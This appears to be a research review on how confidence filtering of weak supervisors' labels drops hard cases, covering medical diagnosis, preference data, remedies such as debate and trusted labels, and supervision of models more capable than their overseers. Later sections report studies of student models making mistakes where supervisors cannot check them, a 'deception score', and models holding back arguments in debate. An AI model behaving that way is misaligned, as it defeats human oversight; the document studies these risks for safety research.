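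Skin cancer is a clearer example of cases that are both hard and serious. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) showed experienced dermatologists 190 images that five neural networks had all misdiagnosed and 80 that all five had diagnosed correctly. The dermatologists' agreement with the recorded diagnosis, measured by kappa, was 0.61 on the correctly diagnosed images and 0.08 on the misdiagnosed ones. Their agreement with one another was also lower on the misdiagnosed images, at 0.28 compared with 0.46. Such disagreements can have a right answer, because a biopsy can usually show whether a lesion is a melanoma or a harmless mole, which are often confused.

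Some of the recorded diagnoses might have been wrong, which would also lead both the networks and the dermatologists to disagree with them. But the dermatologists also disagreed with one another, which suggests that many of the images were hard. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) notes that experts reading bone marrow samples also differ, enough to change the diagnosis in a non-trivial share of cases.

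### Spectrum bias

Medical researchers call it *spectrum bias* when leaving out borderline cases makes a test look better. *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* traces the idea to a 1978 paper by Ransohoff and Feinstein. They found that a test's sensitivity (the share of people with a disease who test positive) and specificity (the share of people without it who test negative) can vary between groups of patients, for example with the severity of the disease. A developer who tries a test only on very sick patients and healthy volunteers will therefore probably overestimate how well it works on everyone else.

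*Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* (Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with COVID-19 antibody tests. The study used blood samples from 856 people in one German county, with a laboratory measure of how well each sample blocked the virus as the reference. Removing the 241 samples with intermediate values raised one test's sensitivity by nearly 10 points, from 85%, and another's to 100%. The new scores were close to the ones the manufacturers had published.

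The size of the effect varies. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, a review of studies of a rapid tuberculosis test, found no material change after excluding the four studies most prone to spectrum bias. But only five studies remained, and the plausible range for the test's sensitivity was 59% to 92%.

Spectrum bias is a problem with evaluation, whereas weak-label filtering changes the training data. Researchers who filter a dataset before dividing it into training and test sets get both problems. The student never trains on the disputed cases, and the test can't measure whether that did any harm.

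### Confidence cutoffs and unequal groups

A confidence cutoff can raise average accuracy without helping all groups equally. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested models that decline to answer when their confidence is low, using five datasets that included photographs, X-rays and text. Average accuracy rose on all five as the models declined more cases, but some groups gained much less than others.

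MultiNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. When the confidence cutoff was raised until the model answered only half of the cases, accuracy rose from 77% to 95% in the second-worst group but only from 65% to 75% in the worst, widening the gap from 12 points to 20. In a task about hair colour in photographs, raising the cutoff lowered accuracy in the worst group. The model had learned a misleading shortcut and made many of its mistakes in that group with high confidence, so the cutoff removed correct answers faster than wrong ones.

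One of the X-ray tasks shows how this can affect the patients who most need help. The model had to detect fluid around the lungs, which doctors commonly treat with a chest tube. Because many patients with fluid already had a tube, a model could learn to look for the tube instead. It would then do badly on patients with fluid but no tube, whose condition might still be undiagnosed and untreated. Raising the cutoff sometimes improved and sometimes lowered accuracy in the group where the model was least accurate.

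These results concern a model's predictions, not its training data. A doctor can take over when a diagnostic program declines to answer, but a student model may still have to handle cases like the ones a filter removed from its training. But a confidence filter applies the same kind of cutoff to the supervisor's answers, so the labels it keeps can be much more accurate for some groups than for others. Jones and colleagues didn't test whether a student trained on those labels would have the same accuracy gap. They found that a cutoff helped all groups if the model was already about equally accurate on each, but training such a model required knowing which group each training example belonged to.

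Other methods for handling wrong labels can also work better for some groups than for others. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) tested training methods designed to tolerate wrong labels and found that they worked better for the larger group. The model's calibration on a minority group, which made up 30% of the data, suffered even when few labels were wrong.

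### When people want different things

People may also disagree because they have different tastes or values, even if the case isn't hard. This is common in preference data, where annotators choose the better of two chatbot answers. Developers often remove the disputed pairs. *Omni-Reward* (2025), for example, dropped 15% of its samples because annotators couldn't reach a consensus.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs on which everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, so anyone who trained on it was already using filtered data.

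The researchers then looked for the causes in a sample of the disputed pairs. Some pairs had more than one.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Only the last row is mainly about difficulty, since one annotator may notice an error that another misses. Most of the other disagreements have low stakes, and dropping a pair because people disagree about bullet points probably does very little harm. But about a sixth of the MultiPref disagreements concerned safety, such as whether a chatbot should explain how to physically discipline a pet, and an agreement filter removes those pairs too.

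Majority voting keeps the disputed pairs but hides the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained to predict people's preferences favoured one answer about as strongly when annotators were divided as when they agreed. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier work showing that majority votes can under-represent some social groups. Dropping the pairs avoids overruling those groups, but then the student doesn't learn where people's values differ.

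### When there is no right answer to lose

The best argument for dropping disputed cases is that some have no right answer, so any single label would be misleading. For example, an image may be too blurred to diagnose. The dermatologists in the skin study had this problem with 18 of the 270 images. *Diagnostic test accuracy of artificial intelligence in screening for referable diabetic retinopathy*, a review of AI eye screening, excluded unreadable and inconclusive images because they could distort estimates of how well the systems work. That is reasonable for measuring accuracy, but the patients still need a diagnosis, and a screening system has to detect when it can't give one.

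Experts don't always agree with themselves either. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice. They repeated their own diagnosis of atypia, in which cells look abnormal but aren't cancerous, only 53% of the time. Preferences can be unstable too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart, and chose the same answer in only 68% of 75 comparisons. Because slight preferences were the least consistent, the researchers tested their models only on pairs where someone had called one answer "much better". *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some annotators' choices don't reflect any underlying preference.

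Missing information is another common reason for disagreement. A separate group of physicians had sorted some HealthBench questions by the kind of uncertainty they involved. The table shows how often physicians disagreed about the chatbots' answers to each kind of question.

| Kind of uncertainty | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Medicine has no clear answer | 13.4% |
| Missing information or unclear wording | 28.0% |

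Physicians did not disagree more often when medicine had no clear answer, perhaps because they could agree that a good reply should acknowledge the uncertainty. They disagreed roughly twice as often when the question was incomplete or unclear. Adding the missing details might resolve some of those disputes, which would be better than discarding the cases. Patients will also ask incomplete questions, so a student model needs examples of when to ask for more information.

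A filter that relies on a model's confidence may not catch these cases. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct option in medical exam questions with one stating that there wasn't enough information to answer. Some models still chose a wrong answer with high confidence. A filter using that confidence would keep the wrong label, whereas a panel of experts might have disagreed and had the case removed.

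Ideally, a filter would drop only the disputes that have no right answer. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) makes a distinction of this kind by removing logically contradictory labels and keeping differences of judgment. Sorting disputes by their cause is harder. In HealthBench, the kind of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and predictions based on simple features of the text were only slightly better than guessing. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that relabelling discarded preference pairs and adding them back improved its models. The reason is unclear, but the paper concludes that some of the discarded pairs were useful.

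## How can hard cases be kept in training, and at what cost?

Hard cases are easy to put back into a training set but difficult to label correctly, because a weak supervisor gets most of them wrong. Remedies differ mainly in where the correct labels come from. Some only rearrange the supervisor's own labels, some rely on the student, and some bring in outside knowledge, which usually costs more. For example, sampling hard mathematics questions more often worked because the final answers were already known and could be used to choose which attempts to keep.

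### A quota for each difficulty level

One remedy is to filter each difficulty level separately and keep the same share of each. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, a single filter kept 540 labels. Keeping 54% of the labels at every level gives a training set of the same size with the original mix of difficulty levels.

| | One filter for all levels | Quota of 54% per level |
|---|---|---|
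| Easy labels kept | 400 | 270 |
| Medium labels kept | 120 | 162 |
| Hard labels kept | 20 | 108 |
| Correct hard labels | 8 | 24 |
| Wrong hard labels | 12 | 84 |
| Accuracy of all kept labels | 90% | 73% |

The quota triples the number of correct hard labels, but it adds between four and five wrong labels for each extra correct one. Label accuracy was 67% before filtering, and the quota loses nearly three-quarters of the gain from filtering. These figures assume that the extra labels are as accurate as the average discarded label of the same difficulty, and that the easy labels stay 95% accurate. If labels with higher confidence are still more likely to be correct below the old cutoff, the quota does slightly better.

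Setting each difficulty level's cutoff to reach the same label accuracy would instead remove hard questions. Even the 20 most confident labels on hard questions were only 40% correct, so a target of 90% would remove almost every hard question.

Either kind of cutoff needs a difficulty estimate, and human ratings measure difficulty only roughly. Using the supervisor's confidence to define the difficulty levels is circular, because a quota for the least confident level keeps labels that the filter was meant to remove.

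### Softer weights instead of removal

Guo and Yang tested their filter and their weighting scheme, which makes doubtful labels count for less, on the same four pairs of models. With training sets of equal size, filtering produced the better student in all eight comparisons on HellaSwag and an ethics test, where the supervisors were right 79% to 89% of the time. On MMLU and school mathematics, where the supervisors were right 6% to 58% of the time, weighting produced the better student in five comparisons and filtering in one, with two ties.

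Weighting may therefore be the better choice when a supervisor finds much of the material hard, but several of the differences are small and the datasets differ in subject. Weighting also leaves wrong labels uncorrected.

Weights can also be used to combine labels from several supervisors. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) studied supervisors that label unfamiliar material, like a radiologist reading scans from a new machine. On 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption, a student trained in the ordinary way did worse than its supervisor. The paper's method, RAVEN, first trains the student only on cases where all the supervisors agree. It then trains on every case, using a weighted average of the supervisors' labels, with weights learned during training.

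RAVEN starts training on cases where the supervisors agree, then brings the hard cases back later. The student usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, without seeing any ground-truth labels. RAVEN beat the best alternative method by 55% in image classification and 57% in text classification. But each supervisor gets a single weight for the whole dataset, so one that is best overall can outweigh another that is better on the hard cases. If every supervisor is wrong about a case, no set of weights will produce the right label.

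### Confident cases that resemble hard ones

A student can sometimes learn a hard pattern from cases that are easy for the supervisor. Suppose a sarcastic film review contains the word "horrible". A supervisor that relies only on that word can label the review correctly, and a capable student can use the label to learn about sarcasm. The student may then correctly label a sarcastic review that contains no obvious word. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) calls cases with both an easy and a hard pattern "overlap points".

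The method for finding these cases first looks for a sharp drop in the supervisor's confidence and treats the cases below it as hard. It then measures how closely each confident case resembles any of the hard ones, and marks the closest matches as overlap points. The hard cases therefore help to choose among the confident ones, even though nobody corrects the hard cases' labels.

In tests on 19 language datasets, a model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised a student model with 8 billion. Students generally did better when overlap points made up more of their training data. But where the method found few overlap points, keeping their share high meant training on a small dataset, and some students did worse than their supervisor.

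To find out where the gains came from, Shin and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which the supervisor couldn't detect the hard pattern. They started with 100 easy cases and 100 hard ones, then added overlap points five at a time. The student gained most on hard cases that lacked the easy pattern. It initially did worse than the supervisor on easy cases because of the wrong labels, but nearly matched it as the overlap grew.

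This is good evidence that a student can improve on hard cases without correct labels for them, at least in a simple setting. The hard pattern must still appear in some cases that the supervisor can label. If a rare disease never occurs alongside familiar signs, selecting similar cases won't teach the student to recognize it. The method can still help decide what data to collect. When one source had many overlap points and another had few, a version of the method that learned which source to favour sometimes produced better students than random sampling.

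### Agreement among supervisors and neighbours

Keeping only the labels that several supervisors agree on favours easy cases, much as a confidence filter does. In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) tried a more balanced selection. They trained a model to judge individual steps in written reasoning about genes, such as whether switching off one gene affects the activity of another. Some supervisors judged a step directly, while others continued the reasoning from that step several times to see how often it led to the known final answer.

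The method measures how much the supervisors agree about a step, and how much they agree on average about the 20 most similar steps. Rating each measure as high or low sorts the steps into four groups. An ordinary filter would keep the group rated high on both. Chan and colleagues instead chose examples so that each group would make up about 25% of the steps, which amounts to a quota based on reliability.

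On a cell type absent from training, a model trained on 100,000 examples chosen this way scored about 64.5%, compared with 64.0% for one trained on all 351,000. When a different model wrote the reasoning, training on the smaller sets led to scores about 1.3 points lower than training on the full set.

The selection keeps steps that the supervisors disagreed about, and some of them seem useful. On a separate task linking genetic variants to disease, adding the group with low agreement on both measures to the most reliable group raised accuracy from 82.4% to 85.5% with one way of finding similar steps, and from 79.0% to 86.2% with another. The researchers had expected the low-agreement group to do harm. They suggest that it mixes real errors with a minority of steps that are merely hard, and they still advise caution in using it.

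It is unclear whether the student learned the hard steps, because disagreement about a step doesn't always mean the step is hard, and no expert checked the step labels. The supervisors could also use the known final answers, which a weak supervisor wouldn't have for a new hard problem.

### Trusted labels for the discarded cases

If someone can label a few hard cases correctly, it makes sense to look for those cases in the discarded set. In the 1,000-question example, 100 trusted labels would cover about 39 hard questions if assigned at random within the discarded set, compared with 20 if assigned at random across all 1,000. Neither method needs difficulty ratings. Adding the 100 examples from the discarded set to the 540 retained ones raises the number of correct hard labels from 8 to 47, the share of hard questions from 4% to 9%, and label accuracy slightly, to 91%.

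*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) describes a method in which an AI model labels most of the data and experts label the cases about which the model is least certain. The method limits the overall share of wrong labels. Every case gets a label, so all of them stay in the dataset. However, experts may never see cases that the model labels wrongly but with confidence.

Whether a labeling budget keeps hard cases also depends on its purpose. *Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling* (2014) considers how to get the highest overall accuracy from paid workers. When money is short, it recommends setting aside the most ambiguous cases and spending on easier ones, which loses hard cases just as a filter does.

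Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, directed human labeling to likely errors in preference data. GPT-4o first chose the better of two answers in every pair, and the researchers trained a scoring model on its choices. Where the model's scores conflicted with a label it had learned from, the label was probably wrong. The researchers reversed the labels with the strongest conflict, sent the next group to people, and left out some of the doubtful pairs in the middle. They then retrained the scoring model and repeated the process.

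Adding human labels for 6% of the pairs raised accuracy at predicting people's preferences between chatbot answers from 74.7% to 89.6%. For summaries, adding them for 7% of the pairs raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%. Each human label brought 15.9 times as much improvement as one on a randomly chosen pair in the first dataset, and 5.3 times as much in the second. Chatbots trained on the resulting labels did slightly better than ones trained on human labels for every pair, perhaps because the method also left out some noisy human judgments.

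Xu and colleagues also repeated each human label four times in the training data and removed doubtful pairs. Without these two steps, five rounds of human labelling improved accuracy by about 1 point on each dataset, compared with 13 and 9 points for the full method. A few correct labels for hard cases can evidently have little effect among many wrong ones, so it may be best to combine trusted labels with a filter. A strict filter helped most in the early rounds, but a looser one that kept more variety did better as the labels became cleaner.

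In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied how many trusted labels are worth buying. They assumed that a trusted label costs $1 and a weak one 10 cents, and trained an 8-billion-parameter student on various mixtures. With $64 or less, it was best to buy only weak labels. With about $250 to $500, a mixture worked best. At $257, for example, the best mixture was about 90% weak, with roughly 135 trusted labels and 1,200 weak ones. From around $1,000, it was best to spend most or all of the money on trusted labels.

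Larger models needed fewer trusted labels. On MMLU, 256 to 1,024 labels elicited most of a 70-billion-parameter model's capability, but didn't reliably do so for the 8-billion-parameter model. These label counts are based on average accuracy on ordinary benchmarks, and hard cases may need more.

Targeting helped much less in this study. Mallen and Belrose used the trusted labels on the cases where the student's predictions were least confident after training on weak labels. This gave 79% accuracy at the $257 budget, compared with 77% when cases were chosen at random, and made no difference at the other budgets. This may be because selecting for low confidence picks out ambiguous cases as well as mislabeled ones, and misses the student's confident errors. Xu and colleagues looked for labels that conflicted with a trained model's predictions, which can also reveal confident errors.

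### Weak labels only where the student needs them

Some questions are hard for the supervisor but not for the student, so the student may be the best source of labels for them. The second training pass that Shi and colleagues tried relies on this. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) decide when to use the student's labels by training a classifier to predict whether the student knows the answer to a question. They train the classifier on a separate set of questions with ground-truth labels.

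When the classifier gives a probability above 80%, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. The table shows the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter student with a 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor.

| Test | Supervisor | All weak labels | Selective use | Ground-truth labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 83.8% | 88.1% | 90.6% | 93.4% |
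| Yes/no reading questions | 78.9% | 80.9% | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| Everyday reasoning | 79.1% | 81.4% | 83.9% | 89.7% |

The method raised scores by about 2.5 points on each test. Removing the classifier lowered scores by 0.7 to 2.5 points, while removing the adjustment to weak labels lowered them by at most 0.7. Most of the benefit therefore came from questions the student could already answer. Questions that neither model can answer stay in the training set, but their unreliable labels barely change.

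The classifier can also fail on subjects it wasn't trained on. After training on school science questions, it ranked a question the student could answer above one the student couldn't 89% of the time on another science test, but only 48% of the time on school mathematics, which is no better than guessing. When the classifier wrongly rates the student's answer as reliable, the student trains on its own mistake, as happens with majority votes.

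In theory, combining what a student model has already learned with weak labels may have limited benefit. Somerstep and colleagues analysed training on a mixture of a strong model's original data and a weak supervisor's labels. In their framework, both sources are biased, so changing the proportions generally can't recover the right answers.

### Helping the supervisor judge hard cases

With help, a supervisor may correctly judge an answer to a problem it can't solve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer and defended it. The same model, acting as a critic, said whether it agreed with the answer and why. A weaker judge then decided whether the answer was right.

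The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's decisions compared with those it made from the defence alone. The measure is macro-F1, which weights correct and incorrect answers equally, however many there are of each.

| Task | Strong model | Judge | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5 122B | Qwen3.5 35B | 65% | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt |
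| Programming | gpt-oss 120B | gpt-oss 20B | 59% | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3 4B | 52% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 29% | 15.7 |

The large gains on the puzzles are encouraging, because the judges could solve few of them alone.

Most of the improvement came from catching wrong answers. In the three successful pairings, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many correct ones as before. That makes the training labels cleaner, but if the judge rejects every answer to a hard question, the student still has no correct solution to learn from.

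Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the criticism for itself. In the gpt-oss pairing, the judge checked the answer in 67% to 82% of the reviewed decisions without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one, when it mostly summarized what the critic had said. Elasky and colleagues treat the two conditions as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings. They also found that a single critique gave nearly all the benefit of a full debate, so this kind of help can take fairly little compute.

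A weak supervisor can also critique a stronger model's answer by suggesting how to revise it, as in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026). This may be easier than solving the problem or grading an answer. Training on these critiques improved the strong model's results on an instruction-following test and on graduate-level science questions. But the method keeps only high-quality critiques, so it could lose hard cases for the same reason a label filter does.

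Another option is to break a hard judgment into smaller ones. In the gene study, for example, the supervisors labeled one step at a time. There were no expert labels for the steps, so it isn't known how much more accurate this made their judgments.

### Reporting results for each difficulty level

Most of these results are averages over a whole test. The large gain in the preference study, for example, could have come mainly from easy pairs or from hard ones. Reporting three figures for each difficulty level would show a filter's effect.

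- The pass rate, or coverage, needs no ground-truth labels, but researchers should give the number of cases too, since a small retained group can have a respectable percentage.
- Label accuracy does need checking, but 100 randomly chosen labels from the retained set at each level are enough to estimate it to within about 10 percentage points.
- Student accuracy should come from an unfiltered test set, alongside the accuracy of a student trained on the same number of unfiltered labels.

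Together, these figures help identify the cause of a problem. A low pass rate with accurate labels means the student has too few hard examples, so collecting more may help. A high pass rate with inaccurate labels suggests an overconfident supervisor. If many hard cases pass with correct labels and the student still fails on them, the filter probably isn't the cause.

Reports should also explain how they define difficulty, and ideally give results both by dataset rating and by the supervisor's measured error rate.

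### What each remedy needs and how it fails

| Remedy | Source of correct labels for hard cases | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota for each level | The supervisor's few correct labels | A difficulty estimate | Adds mostly wrong labels |
| Softer weights | The supervisor, or the best of several | Confidence scores or several supervisors | Leaves wrong labels in place |
| Confident cases that resemble hard ones | None; the student has to transfer the pattern | Hard patterns that also occur in easy cases | Finds too few such cases, or the wrong ones |
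| Balanced levels of agreement | Supervisors that happen to be right | Several supervisors and a good measure of similarity | Can't separate hard cases from errors |
| Targeted trusted labels | An expert | Someone who knows the answers | Misses confident errors; no expert may exist |
| Selective use of weak labels | The student | A classifier trained on ground-truth labels | Reinforces the student's own mistakes |
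| Debate or critique | The supervisor, with help | A better critic and a judge that checks its claims | The judge repeats the critic, or rejects every answer |

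## What does this mean for supervising models more capable than their supervisors?

In the experiments so far, researchers could measure how much filtering hurt the model because they knew the right answers. Once a model is more capable than every available supervisor, nobody can reliably label its hardest cases or check how well it handles them. The labels a confidence filter keeps may still be accurate. But more and more of the model's work will involve the kind of case the filter removes, and ordinary test scores won't show whether the model does that work well.

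### Good scores on a shrinking share of cases

As a model improves, its supervisor still finds the same questions hard, but people give the model different work. In an invented example, a filter keeps 80% of the tasks a supervisor can judge and 5% of those it can't. If 10% of a model's tasks are beyond the supervisor, the filter keeps 72.5% of all tasks. If people use a later model for harder work and that share rises to 60%, the filter keeps only 35%. Tasks beyond the supervisor then make up 60% of the work but about 9% of the training set.

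The supervisor can test the student only on tasks it can judge, which are roughly the ones that pass the filter. If c is the share of tasks that pass and a is the student's accuracy on them, then

c × a ≤ accuracy on all tasks ≤ c × a + (1 − c)

With 95% accuracy on the tasks that pass, the first model's overall accuracy is between 69% and 96%, and the later model's is between 33% and 98%. Each range is as wide as the share of tasks discarded, so even a perfect score on the tasks that pass wouldn't narrow it.

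The low end is probably too pessimistic. Students in the easy-to-hard experiments often did well on harder questions, though those questions all had known answers.

### How the experiments differ from real supervision

Burns and colleagues concede that their experiments may make the problem look easier than it will be, partly because future models may be much better at imitating their supervisors. A model trained on human writing gets a lot of practice predicting what people will say, so a superhuman student could learn to give whatever answer its human supervisor would give. The students in the experiments had no such practice predicting small models, and the largest students copied the supervisor's mistakes less than smaller ones did.

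Weak supervision could work much less well when the student can easily copy the weak labels. A training method that encourages the student to be confident in its own answers recovered about 80% of the performance gap on the original tasks. It recovered about 5% in a test where copying was trivial because the weak label was written into each question.

Filtering reduces this problem but can't remove it. If 30% of the labels are wrong, a student that always answers correctly disagrees with 30% of its training data, while one that imitates the supervisor disagrees with none. If a filter cuts the error rate to 5%, correct answers fit the data almost as well as imitation does. But even if every retained label is right, both students fit the data equally well, so nothing in it favours the correct answer over the supervisor's answer on the cases that the filter removed.

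The other main difference is that the students had probably seen people do similar tasks in their pretraining data. A superhuman model's most valuable knowledge may not appear in any human text, which could make it harder to elicit. Burns and colleagues offer their AlexNet experiment as partial reassurance, because a student pretrained on unlabeled images still outperformed its supervisor. But people can easily recognize objects in photographs, so the experiment tests only part of the concern.

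They add that people may make different kinds of mistakes than small models do, and that future models may learn differently from today's. One check they suggest is to have third-grade children supervise the strongest current models.

### When mistakes can be corrected afterwards

How much these uncertainties matter depends on how much harm a mistake can do. Christiano (2021), in *Low stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if a few decisions can't matter much, so only average behaviour over a long period counts. In such situations, developers can train the model on the decisions it faces. When a new kind of case appears, the model may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the harm becomes serious.

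The formal version uses three quantities. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost, k the delay before retraining takes effect, counted in decisions, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a model that always acts as intended, within a constant multiple of

ρ × k × √T

Dividing by T gives the average loss per decision, which shrinks as the model makes more decisions. If we leave out the constant and set ρ to 1 and k to 100, the bound allows an average loss of 1 after 10,000 decisions and 0.1 after a million. If one decision can lose a million units, the bound allows an average loss of 100,000 units after a million decisions, so it offers no real protection. Mathematicians have proved bounds of this kind for simple learning problems. Christiano expects something similar for neural networks but gives only an informal argument.

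The stakes depend on what the model is allowed to do as well as on the subject. A coding assistant's work is fairly low-stakes if engineers can test and reverse its changes, but high-stakes if the assistant can delete the only backups.

A confidence filter can undermine the argument even when the stakes are low. The argument depends on someone being able to score every decision correctly and on the model training on the cases it meets. If developers filter each new batch of training data, they drop the decisions that supervisors couldn't judge, and each round of retraining misses the same kind of case. People will still notice some mistakes, such as those that crash a program, and developers can then add reliable labels, but the model will keep making the mistakes that nobody notices. Christiano warns that a situation could deteriorate this way through thousands of small steps that people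 don't understand.

In a high-stakes setting, even an obvious failure does its damage before anyone can learn from it. Better average performance does little to make up for that damage, as the earlier calculation of expected loss showed.

### Do students behave worse where the supervisor knows less?

Yang, Shen and colleagues looked for this pattern directly in *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024). They trained weak models to pick the less harmful of two replies, then had them label 4,000 pairs of replies for stronger students. The researchers also gave some students a conflicting goal, either by adding a reward for leaning towards the harmful reply or by also training them on 4,000 examples that favoured helpfulness.

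The conflicting goal caused new mistakes on pairs that the students would otherwise have judged correctly. The researchers then measured where those mistakes fell:

deception score = new mistakes on pairs that the strong model knows and the weak model doesn't ÷ all new mistakes

A pair counts as known to a model if the model, after training on ground-truth labels, gives the right answer a confidence of at least 75%. In the first set of experiments, the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 when the supervisor was the smallest model. Scores rose as the capability gap widened.

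The score shows only where the mistakes are, although its name suggests intent. Some of the rise is expected, because a stronger student can correctly judge more pairs that its supervisor can't. With GPT-2 XL as the supervisor, the score grew faster than the number of such pairs, so Yang and colleagues concluded that stronger models are more prone to deceive.

A simpler explanation is that students are less confident in these answers because the supervisor's labels for them were unreliable. In the paper's example about stealing electricity, the strong model gave the right answer 99% confidence after training on ground-truth labels, but only 53% after training on weak labels. Adding the conflicting goal lowered the 53% to 30%, so a fairly small effect was enough to turn a barely correct answer into a wrong one. One example isn't enough to decide between the explanations, and the researchers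 ran each experiment only once.

They also tested a filter that kept only pairs on which the supervisor gave the correct answer at least 75% confidence. This is better than any practical filter because it uses the true answers to remove the supervisor's confident mistakes, but it still didn't effectively reduce the deception score. Giving less weight to uncertain labels didn't help much either.

This is discouraging for anyone hoping that a cleaner training set will make a student trustworthy everywhere. Even though all the retained labels were correct, a large share of the new mistakes still fell where the supervisor was weakest. But the score is a proportion, so it doesn't show whether filtering changed the number of mistakes.

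Bootstrapping, in which the weak model trained an intermediate model that then labelled data for the strong one, worked better. It consistently lowered the deception score, though Yang and colleagues say there is still much room for improvement.

*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) provides later, related evidence but isn't an exact replication. It measured how many of a student's errors were confident ones on cases where the weak model was unsure. An error counted as one of these if the student gave the correct answer less than 25% confidence and the weak model gave it between 25% and 75%. The table shows the results on two datasets about harmful replies.

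| Weak model's training | Student's training | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | 1.9% | 16.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | 45.7% | 7.3% |

On both datasets, students trained by reinforcement learning made a larger share of these errors than fine-tuned students. The problem was rare in half the settings and severe in one, so it seems to depend heavily on the training method and the data. The study used only Llama models, added no conflicting goal and didn't test a filter.

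Osooli and colleagues suggest using the spread of the student's confidence as an early warning, because it had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the share of such errors. However, they calculated the spread from the student's confidence in the correct answer, so developers couldn't measure it the same way on cases nobody can check. Part of the correlation also follows from the definition, because a student whose confidence always stays close to 50% can't be confidently wrong.

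### Generalization or assisted oversight?

One response to the missing cases is to train the model on cases people can judge and rely on it to generalize to the rest, in the hope that it already has the relevant knowledge from pretraining.

Burns and colleagues list what this kind of plan assumes. The pretrained model must have no long-term goals that would lead it to deceive people, and it must have a concept such as honesty that it extends to new cases in a way people would endorse. The first models that can take over alignment research must also be only moderately superhuman. The researchers don't claim that any of these assumptions holds by default.

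Confidence filtering fits this approach well, because it provides clean examples and leaves the rest to the student. But the student may learn the wrong thing from them. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that use either labelled easy tasks or no labels. In one test, the methods had to judge whether political statements were factually correct, but most of them sorted the statements by political leaning instead. In another, they had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a mathematics problem when one solution had extra punctuation or the approval of a character in the prompt. The methods did worse as the distraction became more noticeable.

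No method was reliable across the tests, and combining the two kinds of method helped only partly. The conditions were deliberately difficult. The easy training task was comparing numbers, which is much further from the test tasks than a moderate filter's easy cases would be from its hard ones. The models also had to judge each statement without reasoning through it. The results show that generalization can fail in this way, but not how often it would in practice. The failure would also have been hard to notice if nobody had known the right answers.

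Another response is to give supervisors enough help to judge the hard cases themselves, an approach called *scalable oversight*. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out how a developer might argue that a system trained this way is safe. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. During training, two AI systems debate an answer and a person judges the result. The argument has four steps:

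1. Training brings both systems close to their best possible play.
2. Systems that play this well give wrong answers only rarely.
3. Continued training keeps errors rare after the system enters use.
4. The setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

The last step uses the low-stakes condition, which is met by having the agent work in a datacentre that has no outside connection and that the company resets after a fixed period, such as 12 hours. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody can yet make a strong argument of this kind. Among other things, developers would have to show that the systems aren't holding back good arguments during training, and they have no established way to do that.

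This method could also drop hard cases. The debate procedure in the sketch gives no answer when small changes in the estimated probabilities would change the result too much. That is safer than giving a wrong answer, but if it happens on many hard questions, the student gets no training on them, just as with a filter. Assistance also depends on the judge, and in the debate experiments described earlier, the judge sometimes repeated the critic's claims without checking them.

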